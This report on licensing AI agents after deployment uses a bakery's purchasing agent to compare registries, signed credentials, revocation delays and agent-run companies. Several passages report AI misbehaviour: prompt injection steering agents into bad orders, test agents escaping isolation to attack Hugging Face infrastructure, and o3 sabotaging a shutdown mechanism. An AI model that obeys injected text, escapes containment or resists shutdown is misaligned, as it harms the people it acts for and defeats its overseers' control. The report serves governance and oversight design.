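# Licensing AI agents as a means of oversight after deployment

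## What is a licence for an AI agent?

A licence for an AI agent is permission for that agent to operate within a stated scope. The scope might be defined by type of task, sector or spending limit. A public or private licensing body grants the licence after the agent or the firm behind it has met set requirements, and can suspend or withdraw it if the agent misbehaves. Most writing on such licences describes proposals. As of late 2026, neither the UK nor the US federal government issues a general licence for AI agents, although older licences, especially in finance, already cover some of what agents do.

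### The agent and the parties around it

An AI agent differs from a chatbot in that it acts. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) defines an agent as an AI system that takes fairly general instructions, makes a plan and carries it out by itself, using tools that affect the world. It might send an email, sign a contract or run code. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, noted that the agents on sale in mid-2025 still needed constant attention, and that users had to type in their name and card details before any purchase went through. The products have since advanced. Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in the UK in November 2026, and the company says it can renew car insurance, chase refunds and buy things online (CNA, *AI financial services trigger regulation warning from UK watchdog*).

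Suppose a small bakery uses an agent to reorder flour, butter and packaging. The model developer is the company that trained the underlying language model. The provider is the company that sells the purchasing service and decides which tools the agent gets. It may have built the service on another company's model. The bakery is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The wholesaler that receives the order is the counterparty.

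Suppose a bakery's AI agent orders 400 sacks of flour when the bakery wanted 40. The wholesaler needs to know whom to bill and, if necessary, whom to sue. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) explains why the bakery may not be clearly liable. Few legal systems hold people liable for acts they could neither foresee nor prevent, and ordinary agency law binds a principal only to acts within the agent's actual or apparent authority. The more general the instruction, the harder it is to say what the bakery authorised. Much of the interest in licensing comes from this uncertainty about liability, because the wholesaler can check a licence before shipping the flour.

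### Licensing beside registration, certification, audit and insurance

Writers on AI policy often use these words loosely. For the bakery's agent they would mean quite different things.

| | What the provider must do | What happens when it lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Enter the agent, or itself, in an official record with a name and an address. It need not meet any standard. | The record no longer shows who answers for the agent. The agent has to stop only if the law makes registration a condition of trading. |
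| Certification | Satisfy a certifying body that the agent meets a published standard, for example on spending limits. | The provider can no longer advertise the certificate. It may go on selling the agent. |
| Audit | Open its logs, settings and staff to an examiner, who writes a report. | Nothing lapses. The report covers a past period and grows stale. |
| Insurance | Answer the insurer's questions, pay the premium and keep to the policy's conditions. | The provider bears its own losses. The agent keeps running unless a law or a contract demands cover. |
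| Licence | Meet requirements in advance, go on meeting them and stay within the scope. | The provider must stop offering the agent for the licensed tasks. |

Existing schemes do not use these labels consistently. Doctors, lawyers and securities brokers "register", but their registration is in substance a licence, because they lose the right to practise if they lose it. Hadfield uses "registration" broadly, for any formal requirement that a person or thing be known to a government agency before it can lawfully take part in an economy. Registration becomes a licence when it depends on meeting a standard and operating without it is unlawful.

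Hadfield describes how that could happen with agents. A legislature first creates a public register so that injured parties can find someone to sue. It then requires anyone dealing with an agent to check first that its registration is valid. Once that duty exists, the authorities can revoke the registration of an agent that breaks the law or does not meet training requirements, and this works as an "off-switch" because the agent loses its economic value. In the bakery's case, the wholesaler's ordering system would check either the registry, which records who holds a registration or licence, with its scope and current status, or a credential, which is a digitally signed statement about the agent that another party can verify. If the authority had revoked the registration, licence or credential before its expiry date, the system would refuse the order.

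This works only if the wholesaler checks, so Hadfield, in her parallel proposal for AI models, would penalise commercial buyers who do not. She also doubts that private registers would be enough, because a private scheme governs only relations among its members, and a stranger harmed by the agent is not a member.

### Why a test before release is not enough

A provider could test the bakery's agent thoroughly before launch, and a regulator could require this. The results would apply to the agent as it was when tested.

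The developer may update the model afterwards. Hadfield notes that an outsider who tests a proprietary model through its public interface cannot easily tell whether the developer has since modified it, or even which model a given request reached. Small changes can also have large effects. She cites an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on examples of insecure code. The model then wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also advised a user unhappy with a spouse to hire a hitman.

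The agent can also change while the model stays the same. Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) describes an assistant that helps people understand their household spending. If a later version recommends loans or helps people apply for them, the provider may have become a credit broker, which can require official authorisation. A new data source, a new permitted action or less human oversight can each alter the legal position, even if the product's overall purpose stays the same. The bakery's agent might start by comparing prices, then place orders, then accept trade credit from suppliers.

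A trial before launch can miss rare failures. Suppose the provider runs 1,000 trial orders and sees no serious mistake. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^1000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003. The trial therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above roughly 0.3%. If customers then place a million orders a month, a rate just under that bound would still produce close to 3,000 orders with serious mistakes each month. The calculation also assumes that the trial orders resemble real ones, which is optimistic because the trial can't include tricks that people invent after launch. The US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects some sellers to shape their web pages to influence agents, and bad actors to go further with prompt injection, in which a model treats outside text as its user's instructions.

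Agents also interact with each other, and Hadfield and Koh expect the results to stay hard to predict, perhaps for a long time. They add that copies of one agent tend to make the same mistakes, so errors do not cancel out across firms. If several hundred bakeries use the same agent and it misreads one wholesaler's price list, they will all over-order in the same week.

These are good reasons for oversight after deployment, but such oversight is not sufficient. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was still testing escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that about 700 agents carried out the attack. A licence that took effect only when a provider put an agent on the market would not have covered any of them.

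### What each party would do after deployment

Two months after launch, the bakery's provider might let the agent accept trade credit, and a supplier might then plant text on its own website that steers the agent into placing overpriced orders.

A regulator would decide which of the agent's tasks need a licence, investigate complaints and act against providers that operate without one. UK regulators already do a version of this without an agent licence. Legal 500 reports that Meta amended its consumer terms for Muse after discussions with the Competition and Markets Authority, and that the authority will keep reviewing how the product works in practice. Meta also agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting arrangement with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. Under a licence, the same reporting could be a condition of staying on the market.

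The licensing body would expect the provider to report the credit feature before switching it on, and would judge whether the earlier test results still applied. It could then widen the agent's licence, limit it to cash purchases or suspend it, and would update the registry so that wholesalers knew. A regulator might do this work itself or leave it to private organisations under its supervision. Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, have proposed a scheme of the second kind, in which a government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses competing private firms to turn them into technical requirements.

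An insurer's main tool is underwriting, which means deciding whether to cover a risk, at what price and on what conditions. It might require a cap on order size, charge more once the agent could borrow, or decline to renew after the overpriced purchases, but it could not forbid the provider to trade. It would also worry about correlated loss, where many insured parties suffer the same loss at once from a common cause, because several hundred bakeries share the agent.

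The auditor would read the logs to compare what the agent did with what the licence allowed, and to establish which model version was running when the bad orders went out. It would then report to whoever commissioned the work. It has no power to stop anything and can examine only what the provider recorded. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes a UK regulators' report in which some respondents asked for traceable logs of agents' actions, because it is hard to work out who is responsible when several agents are involved.

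### Where the idea came from

The first prominent calls were for licensing developers. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to take the licence away.

Two months later Hadfield, the former California judge Tino Cuéllar and the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly proposed a lighter measure, a national registry of large AI models. Developers who wanted to deploy their most advanced models in a country would have to disclose how much computing power and data they had used in training, where the data came from, what safety tests they had run and what they knew of the model's capabilities and risks. They would not have to pass any test, and the government would keep the disclosures confidential. The proposal set the initial threshold just beyond GPT-4, then the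 largest model available. Hadfield recounts that the threshold marked the point where governments could no longer see what companies were building, and that the three did not claim danger began there. Commercial buyers would have to verify a model's registration, so that a suspension could quickly halt its use. Hadfield later carried this mechanism over to agents.

In 2025, Hadfield and the economist Andrew Koh extended the idea of licensing to AI agents, suggesting that a "digital analog of occupational licensing" may be necessary for markets to work efficiently. Like lawyers, agents would need specialised training before working in fields such as law, finance or the management of critical infrastructure. They argue that general-purpose agents behave unpredictably, and that the contracts people normally use to control those who act for them do not control agents well. They give the idea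 a single paragraph and leave hard questions open, including whether public or private bodies should issue the licences and whether some agents are too dangerous to allow into the market at all.

Occupational licences are a useful model for licensing agents, up to a point. They tie permission to a field of work, which is easier to define than a level of capability. But an electrician's licence covers one person, whose skills change slowly, while an agent runs in many copies that a single update can change overnight. Revoking the licence of a popular purchasing agent would also leave all its customers without it at once. A licensing body would probably hesitate to do that, so it would need milder measures that it was willing to use.

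### What exists in late 2026

China has registration regimes for algorithms and chatbots, as Hadfield notes, but those are not licences for agents. Some other country may have gone further than the UK and the US. The closest the US has to an agent licence is a bill, the AI AGENT Act, which would have the Federal Trade Commission register providers of agents that act for consumers on large online platforms. The bill is pending before a Senate committee. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, called the June discussion draft the first draft federal law to deal with the power of agentic AI.

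The UK relies on its existing laws. DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement from a forum of four digital regulators, sets out how those laws apply to personal agents. One of the four, the ICO, has suggested that organisations give each agent a registered owner, a set purpose and set permissions, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026). This would be an internal record that a wholesaler could not look up.

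Only the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the financial regulator, has a licence in operation that applies directly to agents. In a statement of 24 November 2026, it warned that some agent products will need its authorisation at launch and that others may need it later as they develop. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* lists activities that may require authorisation, including payment services, credit broking and financial advice. *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) reports that calling a business a technology provider does not exempt it. The FCA has not asked for new powers over AI, but it plans a framework for agents in finance that would cover their identity and the authority their users delegate to them, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026).

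This kind of authorisation applies to the firm and the regulated activity. A wholesaler can check whether a provider is authorised, but the check reveals nothing about the particular agent that placed an order. Most of what the bakery wants done also falls outside the FCA's perimeter. The agent can compare flour prices without authorisation, and its provider has to consider whether it needs a licence only when the agent pays the wholesaler or arranges the credit.

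## What exactly would be licensed?

A licence needs a holder, and for the bakery's purchasing agent there are at least six candidates: the language model, the agent product built on it, the copy of the product running for this bakery, the provider, the bakery as principal, or a new legal entity set up to run the agent. The choice determines whom the licensing body can discipline. Liability for harm is a separate question, and a legislature could make the licence holder liable or leave the matter to the courts.

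### Six possible holders

If the licence covered the model, the developer would answer to the licensing body. Few licences would be needed, because many products run on the same handful of models. But the developer does not choose the bakery agent's tools or spending limit, and may not know that anyone uses its model to buy flour. If the licence covered the product, the provider that sets the tools and spending limit would answer to the licensing body, and each product, or each version of it, would need its own licence.

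*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) focuses on instances, or running copies of an agent. Each instance consists of the model and its supporting software as set up for one user, with its own history, memory and tools. Two instances of one product can behave differently, so the paper suggests attaching certificates and identifiers to instances. Licensing each instance would require as many licences as there are running copies. An instance has no legal standing and no money, so its provider or principal would have to be responsible for it.

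A provider licence is closest to existing practice. The FCA authorises firms, and the AI AGENT Act would register providers. Such a licence also gives a wholesaler harmed by an agent a business to pursue, usually one with assets. But Chan and colleagues point out that certifying companies could achieve little if large numbers of users modify and deploy their own agents. A baker who downloads an open model and connects it to the shop's bank account, for example, has no outside provider.

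Licensing the principal would be like licensing drivers. The bakery would accept responsibility for what its agent does as a condition of using it, which would remove some doubt about the bakery's liability. But there could be millions of such licences, and most bakers could do little to correct a faulty agent.

A new legal entity would hold the licence and use its own assets to compensate for harm. The number of licences would depend on how many entities the owners created.

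### Why "the same agent" is hard to define

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) begins with an imagined case set in 2030. Someone lets an AI assistant speed up a slow home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out small open-source agents to probe nearby routers. Three months later the FBI comes to the house because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection.

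The assistant and its copies might count as one agent or as 18. The other company's model might count as a separate agent, or as part of the same one because it worked towards the same result. A copy may include only the model, or also its instructions, or the whole conversation so far. An agent can also get a new model, new instructions and new memories one at a time, until nothing of the original remains. Observers can't tell whether two copies are the same agent by watching them, since copies may behave alike while pursuing different goals.

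Agents' lifespans make a register even harder to keep. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), reporting on a workshop about systems of many agents, want identifiers that can follow agents as users fork them into separate versions, clone or merge them, whether the agents last 20 milliseconds or 20 years. Arbel and colleagues expect one check against a registry to take roughly 100 to 300 milliseconds, so the shortest-lived agents would be gone before the check finished. The number of agents would also grow quickly. If 10,000 bakeries each had an agent that created 17 helper agents a day, they would add about five million helpers a month.

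Some purposes do not require counting every agent. Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which ties each action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which separates agents from one another by their goals. Thin identity is enough to discipline a provider or find someone to sue, but thick identity matters if the law is to influence agents directly. They give the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty. If the authorities always punish Anna for what Betty does, and Betty does not care about Anna, Betty has no reason to stop. Similarly, revoking one copy's licence may change nothing if other copies keep pursuing the same goal.

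There is a little experimental evidence on how models treat their copies. Arbel and colleagues cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the researchers told them that no other copy existed. They infer that some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies. A change of prompt is weak evidence for that inference, but the result does suggest that a single running copy may be the wrong target for a penalty.

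### Ten thousand copies and a new model

Suppose the provider runs 10,000 copies of its purchasing agent, one for each bakery. One night it replaces the model they all run on. Each copy keeps its memory, tools and spending limit.

| Licence covers | Licences before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 1, held by the developer | The old licence stands but no longer covers any of the copies. They may continue only if the new model has its own licence. |
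| The product | 1, held by the provider | It lapses if it specifies a version. It survives if it specifies only a name and purpose. |
| The instance | 10,000 | All lapse if the model is part of what defines an instance. |
| The provider | 1 | It survives. |
| The principal | 10,000, one for each bakery | All survive. |
| A new legal entity | From 1 to 10,000 | All survive. |

The licences of the provider, the bakeries and any new entities would survive a model update, even if the new model ordered 400 sacks every time, because none of them depends on how the agent behaves. Licences that depend on its behaviour would either lapse at every update or need a rule about which updates matter. Under Chan and colleagues' definition, an instance includes its model, so all 10,000 copies would be new instances, though a baker whose agent still remembered her suppliers would probably consider it the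 same agent.

Assessing each copy separately would take too much testing to be practical. Repeating the earlier trial for the product takes 1,000 orders per update, while repeating it for every copy takes ten million, or 120 million a year if the model changes monthly.

A combination would probably work better than any one candidate. The provider would hold a licence that lists the approved versions of the product, and each copy would carry a credential pointing to its version. If the provider switched to an unlisted version, it would keep its licence, but none of the 10,000 copies could trade until the licensing body approved the change.

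### A company run by agents

In an academic proposal, Arbel and colleagues would count companies instead of agents. Each company would be an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, owned by identifiable humans and run by AI agents. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Its owners would have to disclose who they are, and a change of ownership would take effect only once it was on the public record.

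Cryptographic keys would control what the A-corp does. The owner would give a managing agent a private key, a secret code for making digital signatures. Anything signed with that key would legally count as the A-corp's act. The manager could also issue tokens with narrower powers to other agents. One copy at the bakery might receive a token for reading price lists, and another a token for buying up to $100 of packaging. A public registry would hold the matching public keys and could limit each key's use by type of asset, amount, market and date. The wholesaler's system would check the signature and the limit, without having to check whether the same copy had placed earlier orders.

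An A-corp ties a signed order to a human owner, which solves the thin identity problem for transactions. It does less when no signature is required. Agents could commit the intrusion in the opening story without identifying an A-corp, because a router with a default password doesn't require a signature. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary use would not protect strangers or stop deceptive agents. They would eventually require agents that act in public to be registered, and require businesses to check the registration. A lighter version would apply only to high-risk fields such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure.

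Their claim about thick identity is more ambitious. An agent needs money and computing power to pursue any goal, and the A-corp would own both. A manager that gave full control to an agent with different goals could lose everything, so it would share its key only with agents whose goals matched its own and give the rest narrow tokens. A-corps that misjudged this would run out of money. The survivors would behave like single agents with stable goals, so fines and damages could influence them.

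The argument rests mostly on economic theory, with an online simulation to show that language models respond to changes in legal incentives. It has not been tested on a real A-corp, because none exists. Competition would remove A-corps that wasted their assets, but an A-corp that profited from harming people without being caught would do well.

Unlike getting a licence, forming an A-corp also requires no test of competence. A licensing body could add a test, but it would then have to name the approved models in the licence, because the A-corp would continue unchanged when its owner replaced them.

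### Werbach's three tiers

*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes registering the agents themselves, at one of three levels. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier, which makes it visible to the legal system. Standard registration records defined attributes and makes the agent a "legal-governance object", a new legal category. It also brings legal protections, which are meant to encourage voluntary registration. Full registration also requires a surety bond and a Ricardian contract. The bond guarantees payment if the registrant fails to meet its obligations, and is posted through a smart contract (a blockchain program that carries out agreed terms automatically). The Ricardian contract, an agreement that both people and software can read, sets out how to resolve disputes.

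Werbach takes the incentives from company law. Limited liability, which caps what owners can lose, would encourage registration. Courts could hold owners personally liable ("pierce the veil") if they abused the protection. He expects the information from registration to make an insurance market possible, and that market to sustain registration without a government mandate. Arbel and colleagues doubt that voluntary adoption would be enough, and they see no need for a blockchain.

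The tiers are closer to registration than to licensing, since none includes a test of the agent's behaviour. Werbach's register lists agents, so its rules would also have to specify whether the provider's 10,000 copies need one identifier or 10,000, and whether a new model needs a new identifier.

### Could owners use a separate entity to escape liability?

Suppose a company with $20,000 in assets runs the purchasing agent, and the agent causes suppliers $500,000 in losses. If limited liability holds, the suppliers recover 4% of their losses, while the owner could keep any profits the company had already paid out. A $200,000 bond would raise the suppliers' recovery to 44%.

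Hadfield and colleagues warn that people could evade liability by offloading it to an agent. They add that existing tort, property and company law may provide accountability without giving agents legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and duties in their own name. Licensing does not require personhood, since a provider can hold a licence today.

Arbel and colleagues reply that owners would still lose their stake, and that courts already hold owners personally liable when they put too little money into a company, mix its assets with their own or use it to hide fraud. They want courts to do so more readily for A-corps, and would accept unlimited liability if experience showed a need. They also argue that making owners pay does not deter harm that the owners could not have prevented. But owners who can't control an agent can still choose not to deploy it, and are more likely to make that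 choice if they would bear the losses.

The replies work best together. Piercing the veil happens only after the harm and requires a lawsuit, which a small supplier may not be able to afford. A bond or a minimum level of assets is in place from the start, but it covers victims' losses only up to its amount. A licensing body could set that amount by task and raise it when the provider raises the agent's spending limit.

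### The proposals in Argentina and Delaware

Two governments have taken up the idea of companies run by agents, but neither had a law in force by late 2026. Wyoming and Tennessee have laws that recognise organisations governed partly by software. Arbel and colleagues regard these laws as a precedent, though the laws were not written for AI agents.

President Javier Milei's government sent a bill to Argentina's Congress at the end of May 2026, according to Gestión's *Milei entra en disputa por su defensa en otorgar personalidad jurídica* (2026). The bill would create the *Sociedad Automatizada*, a company that operates through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no staff for ordinary operations. The company would be liable for harm with its own assets, according to elDiarioAR's *El Gobierno oficializa la reforma societaria*. It would also have to declare the automation in its articles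 and include "Automatizada" in its name, according to Ámbito's *Javier Milei impulsa proyecto para crear empresas sin trabajadores*. A wholesaler would know from the name that it was dealing with an automated company, but not whether anyone had tested the agents.

The bill draws on an academic proposal by the technology executive Emiliano Kargieman. Pessarini reports in *Milei y su plan de crear un «laboratorio de impunidad artificial»* that Kargieman's version included supervisory bodies, insurance, a committee of humans who would share liability, and an off switch. The bill specifies none of these. In August the leader of the governing party's senators said they would amend it to require responsible humans, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*. At the end of September the bill was still in committee.

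Delaware's plan looks more like a licence. In mid-2026 the state announced a draft bill for an "Artificial Intelligence Company", managed by an AI agent and funded by a single member, which could be a person or another company. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) describes the terms. A committee of state officials would decide which companies could enter a 30-month trial. Each company would need a minimum level of capital and would have to tell business partners that they were dealing with an autonomous entity. Its AI would have to check each planned action against built-in limits and keep a detailed log. Arab48's *ولاية ديلاوير الأميركيّة تدرس الاعتراف بشركات يديرها الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports that officials could suspend a company, withdraw its status or ask a court to dissolve it. The draft therefore combines conditions for entry, a limited scope and a power of withdrawal, although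 the scope is still very wide because banking is the only lawful business excluded.

The member would owe nothing for the company's debts unless it left the company short of capital or used the company for fraud or deliberate lawbreaking. Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, expects "an overly generous liability shield", according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*. Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, says the aim is to define who is liable, according to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*. Fasken lists questions the draft does not settle, including what would happen to a company's contracts after a shutdown and who would pay once its capital ran out.

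In October James Comer, chair of the US House Oversight Committee, demanded documents about the plan, WHYY reported in *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency*. At the end of November the draft was pending the return of Delaware's legislature in January 2027.

### Scope, and when to assess again

A licence could limit an agent by task, by sector or by both. Limiting it by task alone is too coarse, because ordering flour for a bakery and ordering drugs for a hospital are the same task but have very different consequences. Limiting it by sector alone would treat an agent that compares drug prices like one that buys the drugs. The licence for the bakery's agent might therefore read "may order food and packaging for small food businesses, up to $2,000 an order, without credit". Hadfield and colleagues take a similar approach to identification, with stricter checks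 for actions such as opening bank accounts, renting AI chips or synthesising biological materials.

They also propose an "agent profile", which would record the agent's principal, the scope of its authority and a "bill of materials" listing the underlying models, the tests they have undergone and the provider. They designed the profile to help counterparties decide whether to trust an agent. A licensing body could also use the bill of materials to decide which changes need its attention.

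There is no settled rule for when a licence should stop being valid. Chan and colleagues leave open when an issuer should revoke a certificate, and note that claims about an agent's future behaviour may become outdated as the agent keeps running. A licence should therefore expire after a fixed period even if the provider changes nothing. If the provider makes changes before then, the issuer's response could depend on what the earlier assessment relied on.

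| Change | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| A cosmetic change to the customer's screen | The provider records it. |
| A new or retrained model, or new standing instructions | Repeat the tests of behaviour across the whole licensed scope. |
| A new tool or a higher spending limit | Test the new power, and check whether it makes existing errors more costly. |
| Less human review | Test again without the reviewer, who may have been catching the agent's mistakes. |
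| A new task or sector | Apply for a wider licence. |
| A new owner of the provider | Check its finances and record. The test results still stand. |

The provider can report a new model only if it knows about the change. If it rents the model from a developer, the licence could require a fixed version or a contract that guarantees notice of changes.

Full retesting before every update would also delay security fixes. For small model updates, the licensing body could first approve a limited release. If each bakery places two orders a day, updating 500 of the 10,000 copies would produce 1,000 orders in a day, as many as the original trial. Those 500 bakeries would bear any losses from early mistakes unless the provider agreed to cover them. A day of ordinary orders would show little about how the agent handles new tricks by suppliers. An urgent fix might therefore go out to the remaining bakeries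 after one day, while a new power, such as buying on trade credit, would wait for a full assessment.

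## How would anyone check a licence, and how would it be withdrawn?

Suppose a licensing body has approved one version of the bakery's purchasing agent for orders of food and packaging up to $2,000. Before accepting an order, the wholesaler's ordering system has to confirm that it comes from a licensed agent and that the licence is still valid. Such licences are only an idea so far, but the technology for checking them already exists because developers built it for documents such as university degrees and driving licences.

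### From issue to revocation

A digital signature depends on two matching keys, which are very long numbers. The licensing body keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. It uses the private key to calculate a signature from the text of the licence, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the text. If someone changes $2,000 in the licence to $20,000, the signature no longer fits, and nobody can feasibly calculate a new one without the private key.

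W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Overview* (2024) describes three roles around a signed document. (W3C is the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web.) In its example, a university issues a degree certificate, the graduate holds it, and an employer's system verifies it before the employer hires anyone. For the bakery's agent, the licensing body would be the issuer, the agent's software the holder and the wholesaler the verifier. The format for such documents, W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2025), became an official W3C Recommendation in May 2025. With a credential in that format, the licence would work like this:

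1. The licensing body issues the credential. It writes down the product version, the scope, the expiry date, the address of a status list and the public key of this copy of the agent, then signs the whole document.
2. The agent presents the credential with its order. Anyone could have copied the file, so the wholesaler's system sends a random number, which the agent signs with its own private key. Only the agent named in the credential should be able to do that.
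3. The wholesaler's system verifies both signatures and the expiry date. It also checks that it accepts this licensing body and that the order falls within the scope.
4. The system looks up the credential's current status. Longley, Sporny and Steele, in *Bitstring Status List v1.0*, specify a compact way to publish this, as a long string of zeros and ones in which each credential has its own position. A one can mean that the issuer has suspended or revoked the credential.
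5. If the agent misbehaves, the licensing body changes the digit. It can change a suspension back later, while a revocation is final. The next time the wholesaler's system fetches the list, it refuses the agent's orders.

The wholesaler needs all of these checks. A credential can pass a status check and still be invalid, according to *Credential Status & Revocation*, documentation from the credential software company walt.id. For example, an expired licence might never have appeared on a list of revoked licences.

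A credential that passes every check may still contain false statements. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), a draft of the standard, states this and leaves verifiers to apply their own rules before relying on the contents. A licensing body's signature would still be valid even if the body had never run the tests it claims to have run.

The signature also proves only that the agent holds the right key. The provider controls the software that stores the key, so it could replace the approved model with a cheaper one and keep signing orders. One of the open questions Chan and colleagues list is how a counterparty can know that a certificate belongs to the agent instance it is dealing with. Until someone answers that, a licensing body would have to rely on inspections and on penalties for providers that swap models without permission.

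### A pseudonymous identifier and an agent profile

Twenty-five people from AI companies, universities, regulators and standards bodies met for two days in August 2026 to design infrastructure for AI agents. In their report on the workshop, Hadfield and colleagues describe a proposed system that ties each agent to a responsible person without naming that person in every transaction.

The agent would first sign up with a third-party registry, which would record its principal and give it a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier". Like a car's number plate, the identifier means little to a passer-by, but an injured party can ask the registry to trace it. "Pairwise" usually means that the agent shows each counterparty a different identifier, so two suppliers cannot combine their records to follow one customer. This protection matters more for purely digital purchases, such as market data, than for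 deliveries, because a wholesaler that delivers flour to a bakery will learn its address anyway.

The registry would also hold the agent profile, which would show who approved the agent's authority. A licence would therefore fit there. Counterparties could query the profile if the agent permitted it.

Those dealing with an agent would decide how much to check according to the risk. A wholesaler might ignore identity for a $20 order of paper bags, confirm that an identifier exists for a $500 order of sugar, and ask for the agent's authority before accepting a $1,900 order of flour. If the agent asked for trade credit, the wholesaler might insist on knowing who the principal was. For sensitive details, the design includes a data escrow, in which a neutral third party stores the information and releases it only through a legal process after an agent has caused harm.

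Hadfield and colleagues think this could begin without new legislation or a new government body, because companies could adapt existing standards. That would make it quick to start, but it also means any counterparty could choose not to check a licence.

### What each body could read

The workshop design includes no rules on what a licensing body, an insurer or an auditor could read in the profile. Sensible rules would give each one access to what it needs for its own decisions and require consent or a stated reason for anything more.

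| | Routine access | Access with consent or for a stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Counterparty | Whether the identifier is genuine, and the licence's scope and status | The principal's name, before giving credit or after a dispute |
| Licensing body | The provider's identity, approved versions, test results and incident reports | Individual customers' orders, while investigating a complaint |
| Insurer | Licence history, order volumes and past losses | The logs behind a claim |
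| Auditor | Logs, settings and model versions for the period of the audit, under a duty of confidence | Customers' names, if it needs them to trace an error |

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a more detailed arrangement for the records of dealings between two companies' agents. Under its legal and technical system, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), the two companies would choose one of three settings in their contract. Under full audit, the shared checking system has access to everything. The second setting shows that an order took place but keeps the values encrypted. The third provides only a cryptographic commitment, which lets someone confirm later that nobody has altered the record.

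The settings would suit the table fairly well. The second would often be enough for an insurer pricing a policy, while an auditor would usually need the first. A provider and a supplier that both disliked scrutiny would choose the third, so the licensing body would have to set a minimum in the licence.

### When a registry works as an off-switch

Revoking a licence by changing a digit on a status list does not stop the agent from running or sending orders. The revocation works only if the businesses that receive those orders refuse them.

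Hadfield compares checking an AI's registration to checks that employers and banks already make. Employers face penalties if they fail to check that a new worker may work in the country, and banks face them if they open an account for an unregistered business. Employers and banks therefore do most of the monitoring, so the state needs fewer inspectors. A similar duty on those who buy AI models or deal with agents would also require foreign providers to register, because domestic businesses could not lawfully deal with them otherwise. She suggests that a model buyer's software might verify the registration every time it sends the model a request.

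This argument depends on the legal duty. If nine in ten wholesalers checked licences voluntarily, a revoked agent could send all its orders to the tenth, and the revocation would have little effect as long as that wholesaler had enough flour. The workshop's optional checks would help careful businesses choose whom to trust and help victims trace an agent, but they would not create an off-switch.

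Arbel and colleagues see two more reasons, besides the problem of strangers and deceptive agents, why market demand for checks would fall short. Some counterparties, such as buyers of illegal goods, prefer anonymity. Others are honest but would rather avoid checks, which cost money and turn customers away, and a business that never checked can claim ignorance.

They therefore propose that agents taking economically significant actions would have to maintain a valid registration and present their credentials, and that businesses and platforms would have to verify those credentials, much as banks verify their customers. A business that failed to check could share liability for any harm the agent caused, an unregistered agent would lose access to the legitimate financial system, and anyone who presented false credentials could face civil or criminal penalties. People who buy things for themselves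 would face no new checks.

The duty to verify works best on businesses that would rather not check, because it penalises them for not checking. It does less for strangers, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle, who has no opportunity to check anything and benefits only from being able to trace the owner later. The duty also assumes that the wholesaler knows it is dealing with an agent, since an agent that passes for a human customer would never have to show a credential. Chan and colleagues suggest tests like CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to tell people from software) as a stopgap, but these work only while agents behave differently from people.

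### How long a revoked agent could keep trading

Three delays separate an agent's first bad action from the moment when everyone refuses it. Someone has to detect the problem and decide to act, which takes a time *D*. The notice then takes a time *S* to spread. Finally, a wholesaler that looked up the licence recently may rely on the stored answer for a further time *C*. If the agent takes *r* actions a minute, it can take up to

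*r* × (*D* + *S* + *C*)

actions before the last wholesaler refuses it. Status lists in W3C's format include a "time to live", in milliseconds, which tells verifiers how long they may keep an answer. For an agent that takes 10 actions a minute, the choice of *C* makes a large difference.

| How long verifiers store the answer | Further actions possible in that time |
|---|---|
| 24 hours | 14,400 |
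| 1 hour | 600 |
| 5 minutes | 50 |

These are upper limits. If wholesalers refresh their answers at different times of day, those that store answers for 24 hours learn of the revocation after 12 hours on average, but the agent can still trade with whichever wholesaler finds out last.

The benefit of a shorter storage time depends on the other two delays. Suppose the licensing body takes two days to detect a fault and decide, and the notice takes an hour to spread. The agent can then take 43,800 actions with a 24-hour store and 29,450 with a five-minute one, a reduction of a third. If automatic monitoring cut detection and decision to ten minutes and the notice took one minute, the totals would be 14,510 and 160. A shorter storage time therefore helps mainly when detection is fast. A licensing body that learns of problems from monthly reports would gain more from improving those reports than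 from shortening the storage time.

The bakery's agent places two orders a day, so if it stores the result of a licence check for 24 hours, each copy could place two more orders after the licence is withdrawn. The provider runs 10,000 copies, which together could place 20,000.

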